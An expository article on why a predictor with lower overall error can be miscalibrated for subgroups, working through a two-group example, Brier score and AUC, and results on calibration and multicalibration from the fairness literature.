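# Overall accuracy and subgroup calibration: why a better predictor can be more wrong about some groups

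## What overall accuracy and subgroup calibration measure

A predictor is a rule that gives each person a number, either the probability of some outcome, such as a heart attack within ten years, or an expected amount, such as next year's insurance claims. Hospitals, insurers, lenders and courts use predictors to decide whom to treat, what to charge and whom to release. Developers usually compare predictors by overall accuracy, which is how close the predictions are to the outcomes on average over everyone. Subgroup calibration is how well the predictions match the outcomes within one group, such as women or people over 70. For example, if a predictor is calibrated for women, 20% of the women it gives a 20% risk have the outcome. More accurate predictors are often better calibrated for groups too, but a change that lowers the average error over a whole population can also move the predictions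 for some group further from that group's outcomes.

### Three predictors for two groups

An invented population of 1,000 people shows how a better predictor can be more wrong about some groups. Group A has 800 members and group B has 200. Half of each group has a certain feature, such as a previous hospital stay. The feature matters a great deal to the outcome in group A but makes no difference in group B.

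| | People | People with the outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, without the feature | 400 | 40 | 0.1 |
| A, with the feature | 400 | 200 | 0.5 |
| B, without the feature | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| B, with the feature | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |

The base rate, meaning the share of people for whom the outcome occurs, is 0.3 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.34 overall.

We compare three predictors. The group-only predictor gives everyone their group's average, which is 0.3 in A and 0.5 in B. The feature-only predictor ignores group membership. Of the 500 people without the feature, 40 + 50 = 90 have the outcome, so it predicts 90/500 = 0.18 for each of them. Of the 500 with the feature, 250 have the outcome, so it predicts 0.5 for each of them. The full predictor uses both group and feature, so it predicts 0.1 for members of A without the feature and 0.5 for everyone else.

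To rank the three by accuracy one needs a measure. Squared error is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, and it works for amounts as well as probabilities. When the outcome is yes or no, statisticians call it the Brier score. With predictions $p_i$ and outcomes $y_i$ (1 if the outcome occurs, 0 if it does not), Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives it as

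$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better. Suppose everyone in some cell of the table gets the prediction $p$, and a share $q$ of them has the outcome. Those with the outcome contribute $(1-p)^2$ each and the rest contribute $p^2$ each, so the cell's average is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2 .$$

The part $q(1-q)$ comes from chance, and no predictor can remove it without more information about the people in the cell. The part $(p-q)^2$ is the cost of predicting $p$ when the truth is $q$. For members of A without the feature, for instance, the group-only predictor scores $0.1 \times 0.9 + (0.3-0.1)^2 = 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13$. The other cells work the same way:

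| Prediction → squared error | Group-only | Feature-only | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, without the feature | 0.3 → 0.13 | 0.18 → 0.0964 | 0.1 → 0.09 |
| A, with the feature | 0.3 → 0.29 | 0.5 → 0.25 | 0.5 → 0.25 |
| B, without the feature | 0.5 → 0.25 | 0.18 → 0.3524 | 0.5 → 0.25 |
| B, with the feature | 0.5 → 0.25 | 0.5 → 0.25 | 0.5 → 0.25 |

The cells hold 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% of the population, and weighting by those shares gives the overall scores:

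- Group-only: 0.4 × 0.13 + 0.4 × 0.29 + 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.218
- Feature-only: 0.4 × 0.0964 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.3524 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.199
- Full: 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.186

No rule using only these two facts can score below 0.186, so the full predictor is the best possible, or Bayes-optimal, predictor. It predicts the true average outcome among people who share the same available information, including group membership. A predictor's excess risk is the amount by which its average loss exceeds the 0.186 minimum. The excess risk is 0.032 for the group-only predictor and 0.013 for the feature-only one, so the feature-only predictor is more accurate by the Brier score.

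### Calibration over everyone and inside each group

A predictor is calibrated if, among people who get the prediction $p$, the average outcome is $p$. Writing $R$ for the prediction and $Y$ for the outcome,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R = p] = p \quad \text{for every value } p \text{ that occurs.}$$

The feature-only predictor passes this test perfectly. It gives 0.18 to 500 people, of whom 90 have the outcome, and 0.5 to another 500, of whom 250 do. In group B, half the members get 0.18 and half get 0.5, so their average prediction is 0.34, but their actual outcome rate is 0.5. The predictions imply 68 cases in B, and there are 100.

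Subgroup bias puts a number on this. It is the average prediction minus the average outcome within a group $g$:

$$b_g = \mathbb{E}[R \mid G = g] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid G = g].$$

The subgroup bias is 0.34 − 0.5 = −0.16 for B and 0.34 − 0.3 = +0.04 for A. (Some authors subtract in the opposite order. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), a positive discrepancy means that the predictions are too low.) The group-only predictor and the full predictor have no subgroup bias in either group.

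Checking calibration over everyone doesn't reveal the problem because it pools the groups. The 500 people at 0.18 consist of 400 from A, whose true rate is 0.1, and 100 from B, whose true rate is 0.5. The prediction is 0.08 too high for A and 0.32 too low for B, which amounts to 32 cases too many in A and 32 too few in B. Weighted by group size, these errors cancel, since 0.8 × 0.08 − 0.2 × 0.32 = 0. Whenever a predictor is calibrated over everyone, the biases of the groups that make up the population must add up to zero when weighted by size. For two groups of 80% and 20%, this means $b_B = -4\,b_A$. The smaller group has the larger error per person, so an error that looks negligible in the majority can accompany a serious one in the minority.

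These errors can cancel even when the groups are the same size. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, constructs a population of 50 men and 50 women in which a model gives everyone a risk of either 0.8 or 0.2. The people given 0.8 are 10 men with a true risk of 0.4 and 40 women with a true risk of 0.9, for an average of 0.8. The people given 0.2 are 40 men with a true risk of 0.1 and 10 women with a true risk of 0.6, for an average of 0.2. A calibration plot for the whole population would therefore show no error. But if doctors treat everyone above a threshold of 0.5, they treat 10 men whose risk is too low to justify it and fail to treat 10 women whose risk is high enough.

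The same thing happens in real data, usually in a milder form. Kelly and Smyth (2022), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained a neural network to detect cardiovascular disease on 70,000 patient records, then adjusted its probabilities with a standard correction. The average gap between the network's confidence in its answers and the share that were right was 0.74 percentage points. When they sorted patients by age, the average gap was 2.04 points, and the network was underconfident by five points or more for younger patients and clearly overconfident for older ones. They also proved that a yes/no classifier can have no calibration error when one sorts people by its score, yet have an average error of 25 points when one sorts them by some other variable.

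The bias in the worked example arises because the missing feature goes with a different rate in each group (0.1 in A and 0.5 in B), while the feature-only predictor gives both groups the same number. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined this condition in general in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. If people with the same features have the same risk whatever their group, the best predictor without group membership is also the best predictor with it, and it is calibrated in every group. Otherwise, withholding membership generally miscalibrates groups. Their simulations supported this, and models that used membership were calibrated in every setting. Withholding membership did no harm when the other features nearly revealed it. On American census survey data, where they predicted income and enrolment in public health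 insurance, miscalibration by race and ethnicity looked minor for both tasks, although statistical tests still detected differences between groups. The mechanism is therefore general, but the size of the miscalibration depends on how much the relationship between features and risk differs across groups, which has to be measured.

Zero subgroup bias is a weak requirement, since it concerns only a group's average. Suppose someone altered the full predictor so that members of B got 0.3 without the feature and 0.7 with it. The average would still be 0.5 and the bias still zero, but half of the people at 0.3 would have the outcome. Subgroup calibration rules this out by asking for calibration separately inside each named group. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, call it calibration by group, and define it for a yes/no outcome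 by

$$P(Y = 1 \mid R = p,\, G = g) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and every group } g .$$

Under this condition a risk of 30% means the same thing whoever gets it.

A predictor can be calibrated in every group and still be unfair to some members of a group. The group-only predictor is calibrated in both A and B, but it treats all members of a group alike. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) points out that a lender could use this kind of predictor to discriminate. If the lender assigns every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average chance of repaying, its predictions are perfectly calibrated for the group, but the members who are good risks lose their loans. If the outcome in the example is repayment, the 400 members of A with the feature have a 0.5 chance of repaying but get a prediction of 0.3.

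Their remedy is multicalibration, which demands approximate calibration inside every member of a large collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups, and the groups may overlap. Leaving aside a technical allowance for very small slices, a predictor is multicalibrated to within $\alpha$ if

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R = v,\, i \in S] - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } S \in \mathcal{C} \text{ and every value } v .$$

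Let $\mathcal{C}$ contain A, B, the people with the feature, the people without it, and the four cells of the table. The group-only predictor then fails because people without the feature who receive a prediction of 0.3 have a true rate of 0.1. The feature-only predictor fails on A and on B. The full predictor passes with $\alpha = 0$. The standard becomes stricter as $\mathcal{C}$ includes more sets. If $\mathcal{C}$ held every possible set of people, only a perfect predictor would pass, and nobody can learn one from a limited sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore restrict $\mathcal{C}$ to sets that are large enough and that a simple computation can identify from the data, such as the people who share a combination of four attributes. They also proved that post-processing, which corrects a finished predictor's outputs without retraining it, can meet the standard without increasing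 squared error.

### Why AUC cannot reveal miscalibration

Many studies report accuracy as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means perfect separation.

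For the feature-only predictor, 250 of the 340 people with the outcome get the higher number, 0.5, and so do 250 of the 660 without it. The chance that the person with the outcome ranks strictly higher is (250/340) × (410/660) = 0.457. The chance of a tie is (250/340) × (250/660) + (90/340) × (410/660) = 0.443. Adding half the chance of a tie to the chance of ranking strictly higher gives 0.678. The same calculation gives 0.571 for the group-only predictor and 0.714 for the full one.

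The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, not their size. *proxymate* (2026) contains a short proof. If $h$ is a strictly increasing function, then $h(R_1) > h(R_0)$ exactly when $R_1 > R_0$, so applying $h$ to every prediction changes none of the comparisons and leaves the AUC the same. For example, halving the full predictor's predictions, to 0.05 and 0.25, leaves its AUC at 0.714, but the expected number of cases falls to 170 when 340 occur. Its Brier score rises from 0.186 to 0.2245, slightly worse than the score from predicting 0.34 for everyone.

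That argument covers a distortion applied to everyone alike. An error confined to one group can change the overall AUC, because it reorders people across groups, but it may also leave it unchanged. Suppose the full predictor gives members of B 0.11 instead of 0.5. They still rank above the members of A without the feature, who get 0.1. They now rank below the members of A with the feature, but those people have the same true rate as B, so ranking either set above the other gets as many comparisons right as wrong. The AUC stays at 0.714, while the predicted number of cases in B falls from 100 to 22. Computing AUC for B alone does not reveal the error either. It is 0.5 for all three original predictors, because nothing they use distinguishes one member of B from another, and it would be 0.5 whatever the bias.

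In practice, one method can also rank cases better than another but give less accurate probabilities. In one face recognition experiment, *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) cut the African-group data available for calibration to 5% of the original. For that group, a new method then had a higher AUC than the standard correction (0.966 against 0.962) but a worse Brier score (0.088 against 0.075). In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) treat discrimination, which AUC measures, and calibration as separate domains and recommend that medical studies assess both.

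### Larger errors, growing errors and errors in one direction

Saying that a predictor is worse for a group can mean that the group has larger errors than another group, that the group's errors grew when a new model replaced an old one, or that predictions for the group are systematically too high or too low. People often conflate these claims, although only some of them are true in the example.

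| | Group-only | Feature-only | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, everyone | 0.218 | 0.199 | 0.186 |
| Brier score, A | 0.210 | 0.173 | 0.170 |
| Brier score, B | 0.250 | 0.301 | 0.250 |
| Subgroup bias, A | 0 | +0.04 | 0 |
| Subgroup bias, B | 0 | −0.16 | 0 |

Under the full predictor, B has a Brier score of 0.25 and A has 0.17. Outcomes in B are a coin toss given the available facts, while outcomes in A are more predictable, so the gap comes from how hard each group's outcomes are to predict, not from a flaw in the predictor. Pfohl and colleagues examined a range of ways groups can differ and found none in which optimal prediction guaranteed equal performance. Using simulations built on American health survey data, Hoessly shows that comparing Brier scores across populations can be misleading. Correct probabilities of smoking had a median Brier score of 0.168, while probabilities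 of osteoporosis that were 0.1 too high for everyone had a much better score of 0.064.

Separating the causes of a gap between groups can make it more informative. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) does this for a model evaluated on intensive-care records by recalibrating the model within each group. The part of the gap that disappears is due to calibration, and the part that remains reflects how well the scores separate patients. On a public subsample, the scores separated patients better among African Americans, but calibration was so much worse for this group that it outweighed the advantage.

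Comparing two models on the same group avoids the difficulty, because how hard the group is to predict is the same for both. Moving from the group-only to the feature-only predictor raises B's Brier score from 0.25 to 0.301 and lowers A's from 0.21 to 0.173. Since A is four times as large, the average improves. But an increase in a group's error does not by itself show that its predictions are systematically too high or too low. The altered predictor that gives members of B either 0.3 or 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.29 for them, above the group-only predictor's 0.25, but no subgroup bias.

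Predictions for a group can become more accurate while also becoming too high or too low on average. The feature-only predictor is more accurate for group A than the group-only one, but its predictions for that group are 0.04 too high on average. The Brier score cannot show whether errors tend in one direction, because it squares each gap between prediction and outcome and so discards the sign. Hoessly simulated one set of predictions that were all 0.1 above the true probabilities and another that were 0.1 above or below at random. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176, but the average prediction exceeded the average outcome by 0.095 in the first set and by 0 in the second. The sign matters to the people concerned because errors in both directions partly offset each other across a group, whereas consistently underestimating a group's risk keeps its members below the treatment threshold too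 often.

Treatment can also make an unbiased model look biased. If doctors successfully treat the patients a model flags, fewer of them have the outcome, and the model appears to have overestimated their risk. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* therefore compares predictions with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment.

### Origins in weather forecasting and educational testing

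Calibration comes from the study of weather forecasts, where older work also called it reliability. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) credits the meteorological researchers Murphy and Winkler with the first plots of forecast probability against observed frequency. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gave the definition that most later authors repeat, under which, for example, about 30% of the events that a forecaster gives a 30% probability should occur in the long run. Dawid noted that this is a minimal virtue, since a forecaster who announced the long-run frequency of rain every day would be calibrated.

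Dawid's main theorem is that a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent must expect to be calibrated on any subset of days, as long as the choice of a day does not depend on that day's outcome. One of his examples, put in terms of rain, already shows the problem with group B. If a forecaster treats the days as independent, each forecast is roughly the share of rainy days so far. These forecasts are calibrated over all days, but if rain tends to follow rain, they are too low on days after a wet one.

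The idea was used as a test of fairness before Dawid's paper, and that use arose separately. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers and federally funded universities, critics asked whether standardised tests were discriminatory. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, a bulletin of the Educational Testing Service, called a test biased for a subgroup if predictions from it showed "consistent nonzero errors" for the subgroup's members. In present terms, that is subgroup bias in an expected amount, here a student's college grades. She compared Black and white students at three integrated colleges. At two, she found no significant difference between the groups' lines relating SAT scores to grades. At the third, a single line for both groups predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Her journal article *Test Bias* (1968) brought the study to a wider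 readership.

Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) report in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that later, larger studies also found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades. They remark that this may mean the grades were more biased than the test. Calibration cannot settle that question because it treats the recorded outcome as the truth. Other researchers they cite, including Thorndike in the early 1970s, objected that Cleary's criterion ignores how often a test wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts people, and that these rates differ between groups when their base rates differ.

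## Why a lower average error leaves subgroup errors open

In the two-group example, squared error fell while the bias for group B grew. That population was invented, but a short derivation shows when the same thing can happen in any population and how large the bias can become.

### Splitting excess risk by group

Let $f^*$ be the best possible predictor. Any predictor's error for a person then has two parts:

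$$R - Y = (R - f^*) + (f^* - Y).$$

The gap $f^* - Y$ is pure chance. It averages zero among people who share the same information, so the cross term vanishes when we square both sides and average over everyone:

$$\mathbb{E}[(R-Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(R-f^*)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(f^*-Y)^2].$$

The last term is the squared error of the best possible predictor. Excess risk, written $\varepsilon$, is therefore the average squared gap between the predictor and $f^*$.

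Within a group, the average of a squared gap equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gap. The average gap between $R$ and $f^*$ in group $g$ is the subgroup bias $b_g$, because $f^*$ and the outcomes have the same average there. Let $\pi_g$ be the group's share of the population and $v_g$ the variance of $R - f^*$ within the group. Then

$$\varepsilon = \sum_g \pi_g\,\bigl(b_g^2 + v_g\bigr).$$

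This holds for probabilities and for amounts, and for any set of groups that divides up the population.

The variance $v_g$ is large when a predictor distinguishes poorly between members of a group, predicting too high for some and too low for others. The formula adds $v_g$ to the squared bias, so a change that raises one term still lowers squared error if it reduces the other by more. Replacing the group-only predictor with the feature-only one cut the variance term from 0.032 to 0.0064 and raised the bias term from 0 to 0.0064, so squared error fell by 0.0192.

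A bias confined to a small group adds very little to the overall squared error, because the formula squares the bias and then multiplies it by the group's share of the population. Suppose a new model's predictions are 0.2 too low for 1% of the population, a group for which the old model had no bias. That adds 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004. The new model still has a lower overall error than the old one if it reduces the variance term by more than 0.0004, which is about a fiftieth of the gain in the two-group example.

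### Where the bias sits in the Brier score

Statisticians usually split the Brier score in a different way. Let $c(R) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid R]$ be the outcome rate among people who get a given prediction, and $\bar y$ the base rate. Then

$$BS = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(R - c(R))^2]}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(c(R))}_{\text{resolution}} + \;\bar y(1-\bar y).$$

Resolution is high when people with different predictions have very different outcome rates. The group-only and feature-only predictors share the same base rate and have zero calibration error over everyone, so their scores differ only in resolution, which is 0.0064 for the group-only predictor and 0.0256 for the feature-only one. The feature-only predictor therefore scores better on these measures, but none of them includes its bias of −0.16 in group B.

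The resolution term includes the effect of the bias but doesn't show it separately. Resolution can be at most $\mathrm{Var}(f^*)$, and it falls short of this by the average variance of $f^*$ among people who share a prediction. Among the people to whom the feature-only predictor gives 0.18, the true chances differ by group, which produces the bias. The resolution term would be the same if those differences were scattered evenly across both groups.

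Applying the split within each group distinguishes the two situations. In group B, the feature-only predictor has a calibration error of 0.0512 and no resolution, so all of the group's excess risk is calibration error. In any group, the squared bias is at most the group's calibration error, which is at most its excess risk.

### A limit on subgroup bias

None of the terms in the sum over groups is negative, so no single one can exceed the total. Hence $\pi_g b_g^2 \le \varepsilon$, and

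$$|b_g| \le \sqrt{\varepsilon / \pi_g}.$$

Low excess risk therefore does guarantee something about every group, though much less about small ones:

| Group's share of the population | Limit if ε = 0.01 | Limit if ε = 0.001 | Limit if ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

A limit of 1 rules nothing out, because the error in a probability can't exceed 1, but the other limits can be reached. For example, a predictor that is exactly right about 99% of people and 0.32 too low for the remaining 1% has an excess risk of about 0.001. If we also require the average prediction over everyone to be correct, the rest of the population must have an opposite bias, and the limit tightens to $\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\pi_g)/\pi_g}$. With an excess risk of 0.001, this lowers the limit from 0.045 to 0.032 for a group that makes up half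 the population, but barely changes it for a 1% group.

The inequality limits each model's bias separately, so a model with a lower limit can still be more biased. The group-only predictor's excess risk of 0.032 permits a bias of up to 0.4 in group B, but its actual bias is zero. The feature-only predictor's lower excess risk permits at most 0.25, and its actual bias is 0.16 in size. The inequality guarantees that a more accurate model is less biased for a group only when the new model's limit is below the old model's bias, that is, when $\varepsilon_{\text{new}} < \pi_g b_{\text{old}}^2$. If the old model was off by 0.1 for a group that makes up 1% of the population, the new model's excess risk would have to be below 0.0001 to guarantee a smaller bias.

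In practice, excess risk is also usually unknown. Developers can measure a model's loss, but to get its excess risk they would have to subtract the loss of $f^*$, which nobody observes. A Brier score of 0.186 could come from a perfect predictor of a noisy outcome or a poor predictor of an easy one. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, accept that experimental data cannot, in general, distinguish these cases. Comparing two models on the same people reveals the difference in their excess risk, so the worse model's excess risk is at least that large. But the limit on bias requires an upper bound on excess risk, which comparing models cannot provide. Subgroup bias is much easier to estimate, since it takes only predictions, outcomes and group labels. I expect the inequality to be more useful for explaining why good models are often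 roughly right about large groups than for certifying any particular model.

### Calibration as a by-product of ordinary training

Liu and colleagues asked whether developers have to impose calibration by group or whether training produces it anyway. They consider a yes/no outcome, a predictor built from features $X$, and a group attribute $A$ that the features may or may not reveal. Training is "unconstrained", meaning that it minimises average loss over some class of models with no fairness requirement. The loss can be squared error, the logistic loss used in logistic regression, or any other that grows at least as fast as the squared gap and is smallest on average at the true probability. The benchmark $f^*$ uses both $X$ and $A$.

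They measure two departures from fairness between groups:

$$\text{calibration gap} = \mathbb{E}\bigl|R - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, A]\bigr|, \qquad \text{sufficiency gap} = \mathbb{E}\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, A]\bigr|.$$

Sufficiency requires only that people with the same prediction have the same outcome rate in every group. A predictor that gave everyone half their true risk would have no sufficiency gap, although it would be badly calibrated.

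The main theorem bounds both gaps by $4\sqrt{\varepsilon/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ depends on the loss and equals 1 for squared error. For the calibration gap under squared error, the proof gives the sharper bound $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ over everyone and $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\pi_g}$ within one group. This is the same limit as the one on bias, although calibration is a stronger property, and it holds for a similar reason. Among members of a group who share a prediction, the outcome rate is the average of $f^*$, so the calibration gap comes from averaging $R - f^*$ over those people. Errors in opposite directions cancel, and what remains cannot be larger than the typical size of the individual errors.

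How much this guarantees depends on how small the excess risk can get. For squared error, Liu and colleagues break it down further. With $\mathcal{F}$ for the class of models, $L$ for average loss and $f^U = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ for the best predictor that uses the features alone,

$$\varepsilon = \underbrace{L(R) - \min_{\mathcal{F}} L}_{\text{imperfect training}} + \underbrace{\min_{\mathcal{F}} L - L(f^U)}_{\text{limits of the class}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(f^* \mid X)\bigr]}_{\text{missing group information}} .$$

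More data reduces the excess risk from imperfect training, and a richer class of models reduces the excess risk from the limits of the class. Neither reduces the excess risk from missing group information. The feature-only predictor is already the best one that uses the feature alone, so all of its excess risk comes from missing group information.

The square root makes the guarantee weak, and Liu and colleagues show that it cannot be removed. In their construction, people are spread evenly around a circle, and the chance of the outcome changes smoothly from 1/4 at one point to 3/4 at the opposite point. The model has to learn the direction of this slope. A randomly chosen line through the centre splits the population into two groups. A least-squares fit to $n$ people has an excess risk of order $1/n$, but its calibration gap is at least of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, with a probability that does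 not shrink as $n$ grows. A hundred times more data thus divides the excess risk by 100 but the gap by only 10. No other way of fitting a linear score to the data does substantially better in this construction. In a variant where the smallest groups have a share $p$ of the population, the gap for such a group is of order $1/\sqrt{pn}$.

The paper also covers two other fairness criteria. Independence asks for the same distribution of predictions in every group. Separation asks for this only among people with the same outcome, and is closely related to equal error rates. Let $Q$ be the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall base rate, and $C$ the share of the variance in outcomes that even $f^*$ leaves unexplained. For average predictions, Liu and colleagues prove

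$$\text{separation gap} \ge C\,Q - 2\sqrt{\varepsilon/\kappa},$$

and, for independence, a gap of at least $Q$ minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If base rates differ and the outcome is not perfectly predictable, a model close to $f^*$ must therefore violate both.

The paper's abstract slightly overstates the inequality by describing a stronger violation of separation at lower excess risk. The inequality guarantees a minimum separation gap that rises as excess risk falls, but the gap itself can move either way above that minimum. In the two-group example, excess risk drops from 0.032 to 0.013 to 0 across the three predictors, while the separation gap goes from 0.062 to 0.023 and back up to 0.053.

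Liu and colleagues tested the link between excess risk and sufficiency by using logistic regression to predict whether each of the 48,842 people in the Adult dataset earns more than $50,000. They sorted people into tenths by score and compared outcome rates by gender and by race. The 95% confidence intervals for the groups overlapped in every tenth, even when the model did not use the group variable. Small groups have wide intervals, however, so this test is lenient for them. More informatively, training on more people lowered both the loss and the sufficiency gap, while using fewer features or a stronger penalty on large coefficients raised both. The separation gap did not shrink with more data. These experiments made gradual changes to one type of model, so they don't show what happens when a developer replaces it with another type.

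### Large neural networks far from the best predictor

Liu and colleagues' theorem is informative only for models close to $f^*$, and there is little reason to think most models are. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) avoids this limitation by comparing a network with a slightly larger network instead of with $f^*$.

They begin with a lemma that earlier work on multicalibration had used. Let an auditor be a function $c$ that takes a person's features and prediction and returns a number between −1 and 1. An auditor for a group, for instance, returns 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Let $\beta = \mathbb{E}[c \cdot (Y - R)]$ be the average error that the auditor picks up. Adding $\beta c$ to the predictions gives

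$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - R - \beta c)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(Y-R)^2] - 2\beta^2 + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[c^2] \le \mathbb{E}[(Y-R)^2] - \beta^2 ,$$

and cutting off any predictions below 0 or above 1 can only help. So whenever an auditor finds an error of size $\beta$, there is a correction that lowers squared error by at least $\beta^2$.

A model with the lowest loss in its class can therefore have a group error only if the corrected predictor lies outside the class. This happens easily with simple models. A logistic regression adjusted for some group over some range of predictions is generally no longer a logistic regression. Błasiok and colleagues note that the lowest-loss logistic regression may not even be calibrated over the whole population. Neural networks can incorporate corrections much more easily. If the predictor is a network with $n$ nodes (its basic computing units) and the auditor is a network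 with $k$ nodes, a network with $n + k + 2$ nodes can compute the corrected predictor.

The rest of the proof is a counting argument. The lowest loss that networks of a given size can reach never rises with size, and it always lies between 0 and 1. It can't keep dropping by a sizeable amount forever. For any $\alpha > 0$, there are at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ sizes at which another $k + 2$ nodes would save more than $\alpha$. At every other size, a network whose loss is within $\tau$ of the lowest for that size satisfies

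$$|\beta| \le \sqrt{\alpha + \tau} \quad \text{for every auditor with } k \text{ nodes.}$$

This is multicalibration, in a version that weights each error by the share of people it affects.

For a single group, the argument leads back to a familiar formula. Removing the bias $b_g$ completely would lower squared error by $\pi_g b_g^2$. If an auditor with $k$ nodes can identify the group, then

$$|b_g| \le \sqrt{(\alpha + \tau)/\pi_g}.$$

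The limit now depends on the shortfall in training and the amount by which a few more nodes could reduce the loss, rather than on excess risk. Both may be tiny even when the network is much less accurate than $f^*$.

The theorem is still demanding. For auditors with 98 nodes and $\alpha = 0.0001$, the bias for a group of 1% is at most 0.1 with perfect training, but the theorem exempts up to a million network sizes. Lowering the limit to 0.01 requires $\alpha = 0.000001$ and exempts up to 100 million. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a developer who picks a size more or less arbitrarily from a large range is unlikely to hit an exempt one. They also prove that developers can avoid the exempt sizes by choosing the size as well as the weights and adding a small penalty to the loss for each node.

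Such exceptions do occur in at least one simpler class of models, in which each function depends on only a few of many yes/no inputs. If the outcome is the majority vote of all the inputs, a function that leaves out $k$ of them always makes an error that can be detected from those $k$ inputs. The number of exceptions matches the general count up to a constant factor.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data and training that gets close to the lowest possible loss. It covers only groups that a small network can identify from the features. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding from it that "fairness comes for free from optimizing neural networks", and they leave open whether networks used in practice are multicalibrated.

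### Later work on what a model must be able to express

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, call the 2023 result non-constructive because it does not identify which groups a particular network covers. They study a procedure that trains in rounds, where each round's model receives the previous prediction as an extra feature, and identify exactly which adjustments the models must be able to make. If the models can add a constant to the predictions for everyone in a group, the procedure removes nearly all of that group's bias. For multicalibration, the models must also be able to limit the adjustment to people whose current prediction falls in a certain interval, and the final predictions must be rounded to a limited set of values. Models that can express more adjustments need more data.

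Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, provide a version that developers can run with standard software. After training a model, they fit a collection of small decision trees that split on the model's prediction and on group membership, and add the result to the prediction. They prove that the remaining multicalibration error is at most

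$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{loss}} + \varepsilon_{\text{round}}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{loss}}$ is the loss that a second pass of the same fitting would save and $\varepsilon_{\text{round}}$ is the loss that rounding adds. Unlike excess risk, the saving from a second pass is something developers can estimate, by running one. On six prediction tasks, a second pass lowered the squared error on test data by 0.0001 at most.

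On five of the six tasks, the models had higher multicalibration error before correction than after it, so ordinary training had not been enough. On skin lesion images, the correction cut squared error from 0.226 to 0.148, so the original network was much less accurate than it could easily have been. Calibration error for the worst group fell from 0.29 to 0.09. The exception was predicting travel times, where the original model already had low multicalibration error and the correction lowered squared error only from 0.0302 to 0.0298. Both results are what we would expect from the lemma.

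According to *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), multicalibration over a rich enough collection of groups makes a predictor's loss low, though calibration alone does not.

### How a subgroup bias survives training

For a sizeable group to end up with a large bias, something must keep the model away from $f^*$, or $f^*$ must itself be the wrong thing to predict. There are five main ways for this to happen:

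- The class of models is too restricted to express the correction. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, point out that linear regression balances its errors along every feature it includes. If one of the features is an indicator for women, the average error for women in the training data is zero. But this does not extend to women over 70 unless the model has a term for them.

- The model lacks group information that matters to the outcome, and the other features do not reveal it. Collecting more records of the same kind does not help.

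- Regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, shrinks the correction. Suppose a group needs an adjustment of $d$ and training adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the square of the adjustment. The best compromise leaves a bias of size $d\lambda/(\pi_g + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, that is 2% of $d$ for half the population and 50% of $d$ for a group of 1%.

- Data on the group are scarce. A group of 1% has 100 members in a training set of 10,000. If its base rate is 0.3, the rate among those 100 people will typically miss the true one by about 0.046. Anyone checking the model on a test set of the same size faces the same uncertainty.

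- Training aims at the wrong target. All these guarantees concern the recorded outcome $Y$. If the quantity of interest is some other outcome $Z$, the bias for $Z$ is $b_g$ plus the group's average of $Y - Z$, and better predictions of $Y$ leave that second part as it was. The loss can also be wrong for the purpose. A model that minimises absolute error predicts medians, so if most drivers in every category make no claim, it predicts claims of zero for everyone. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found a related effect in language models, for calibration over all questions instead of by group. Models trained only to predict text gave well-calibrated short answers to questions, and further training with reinforcement learning to follow instructions systematically broke this.

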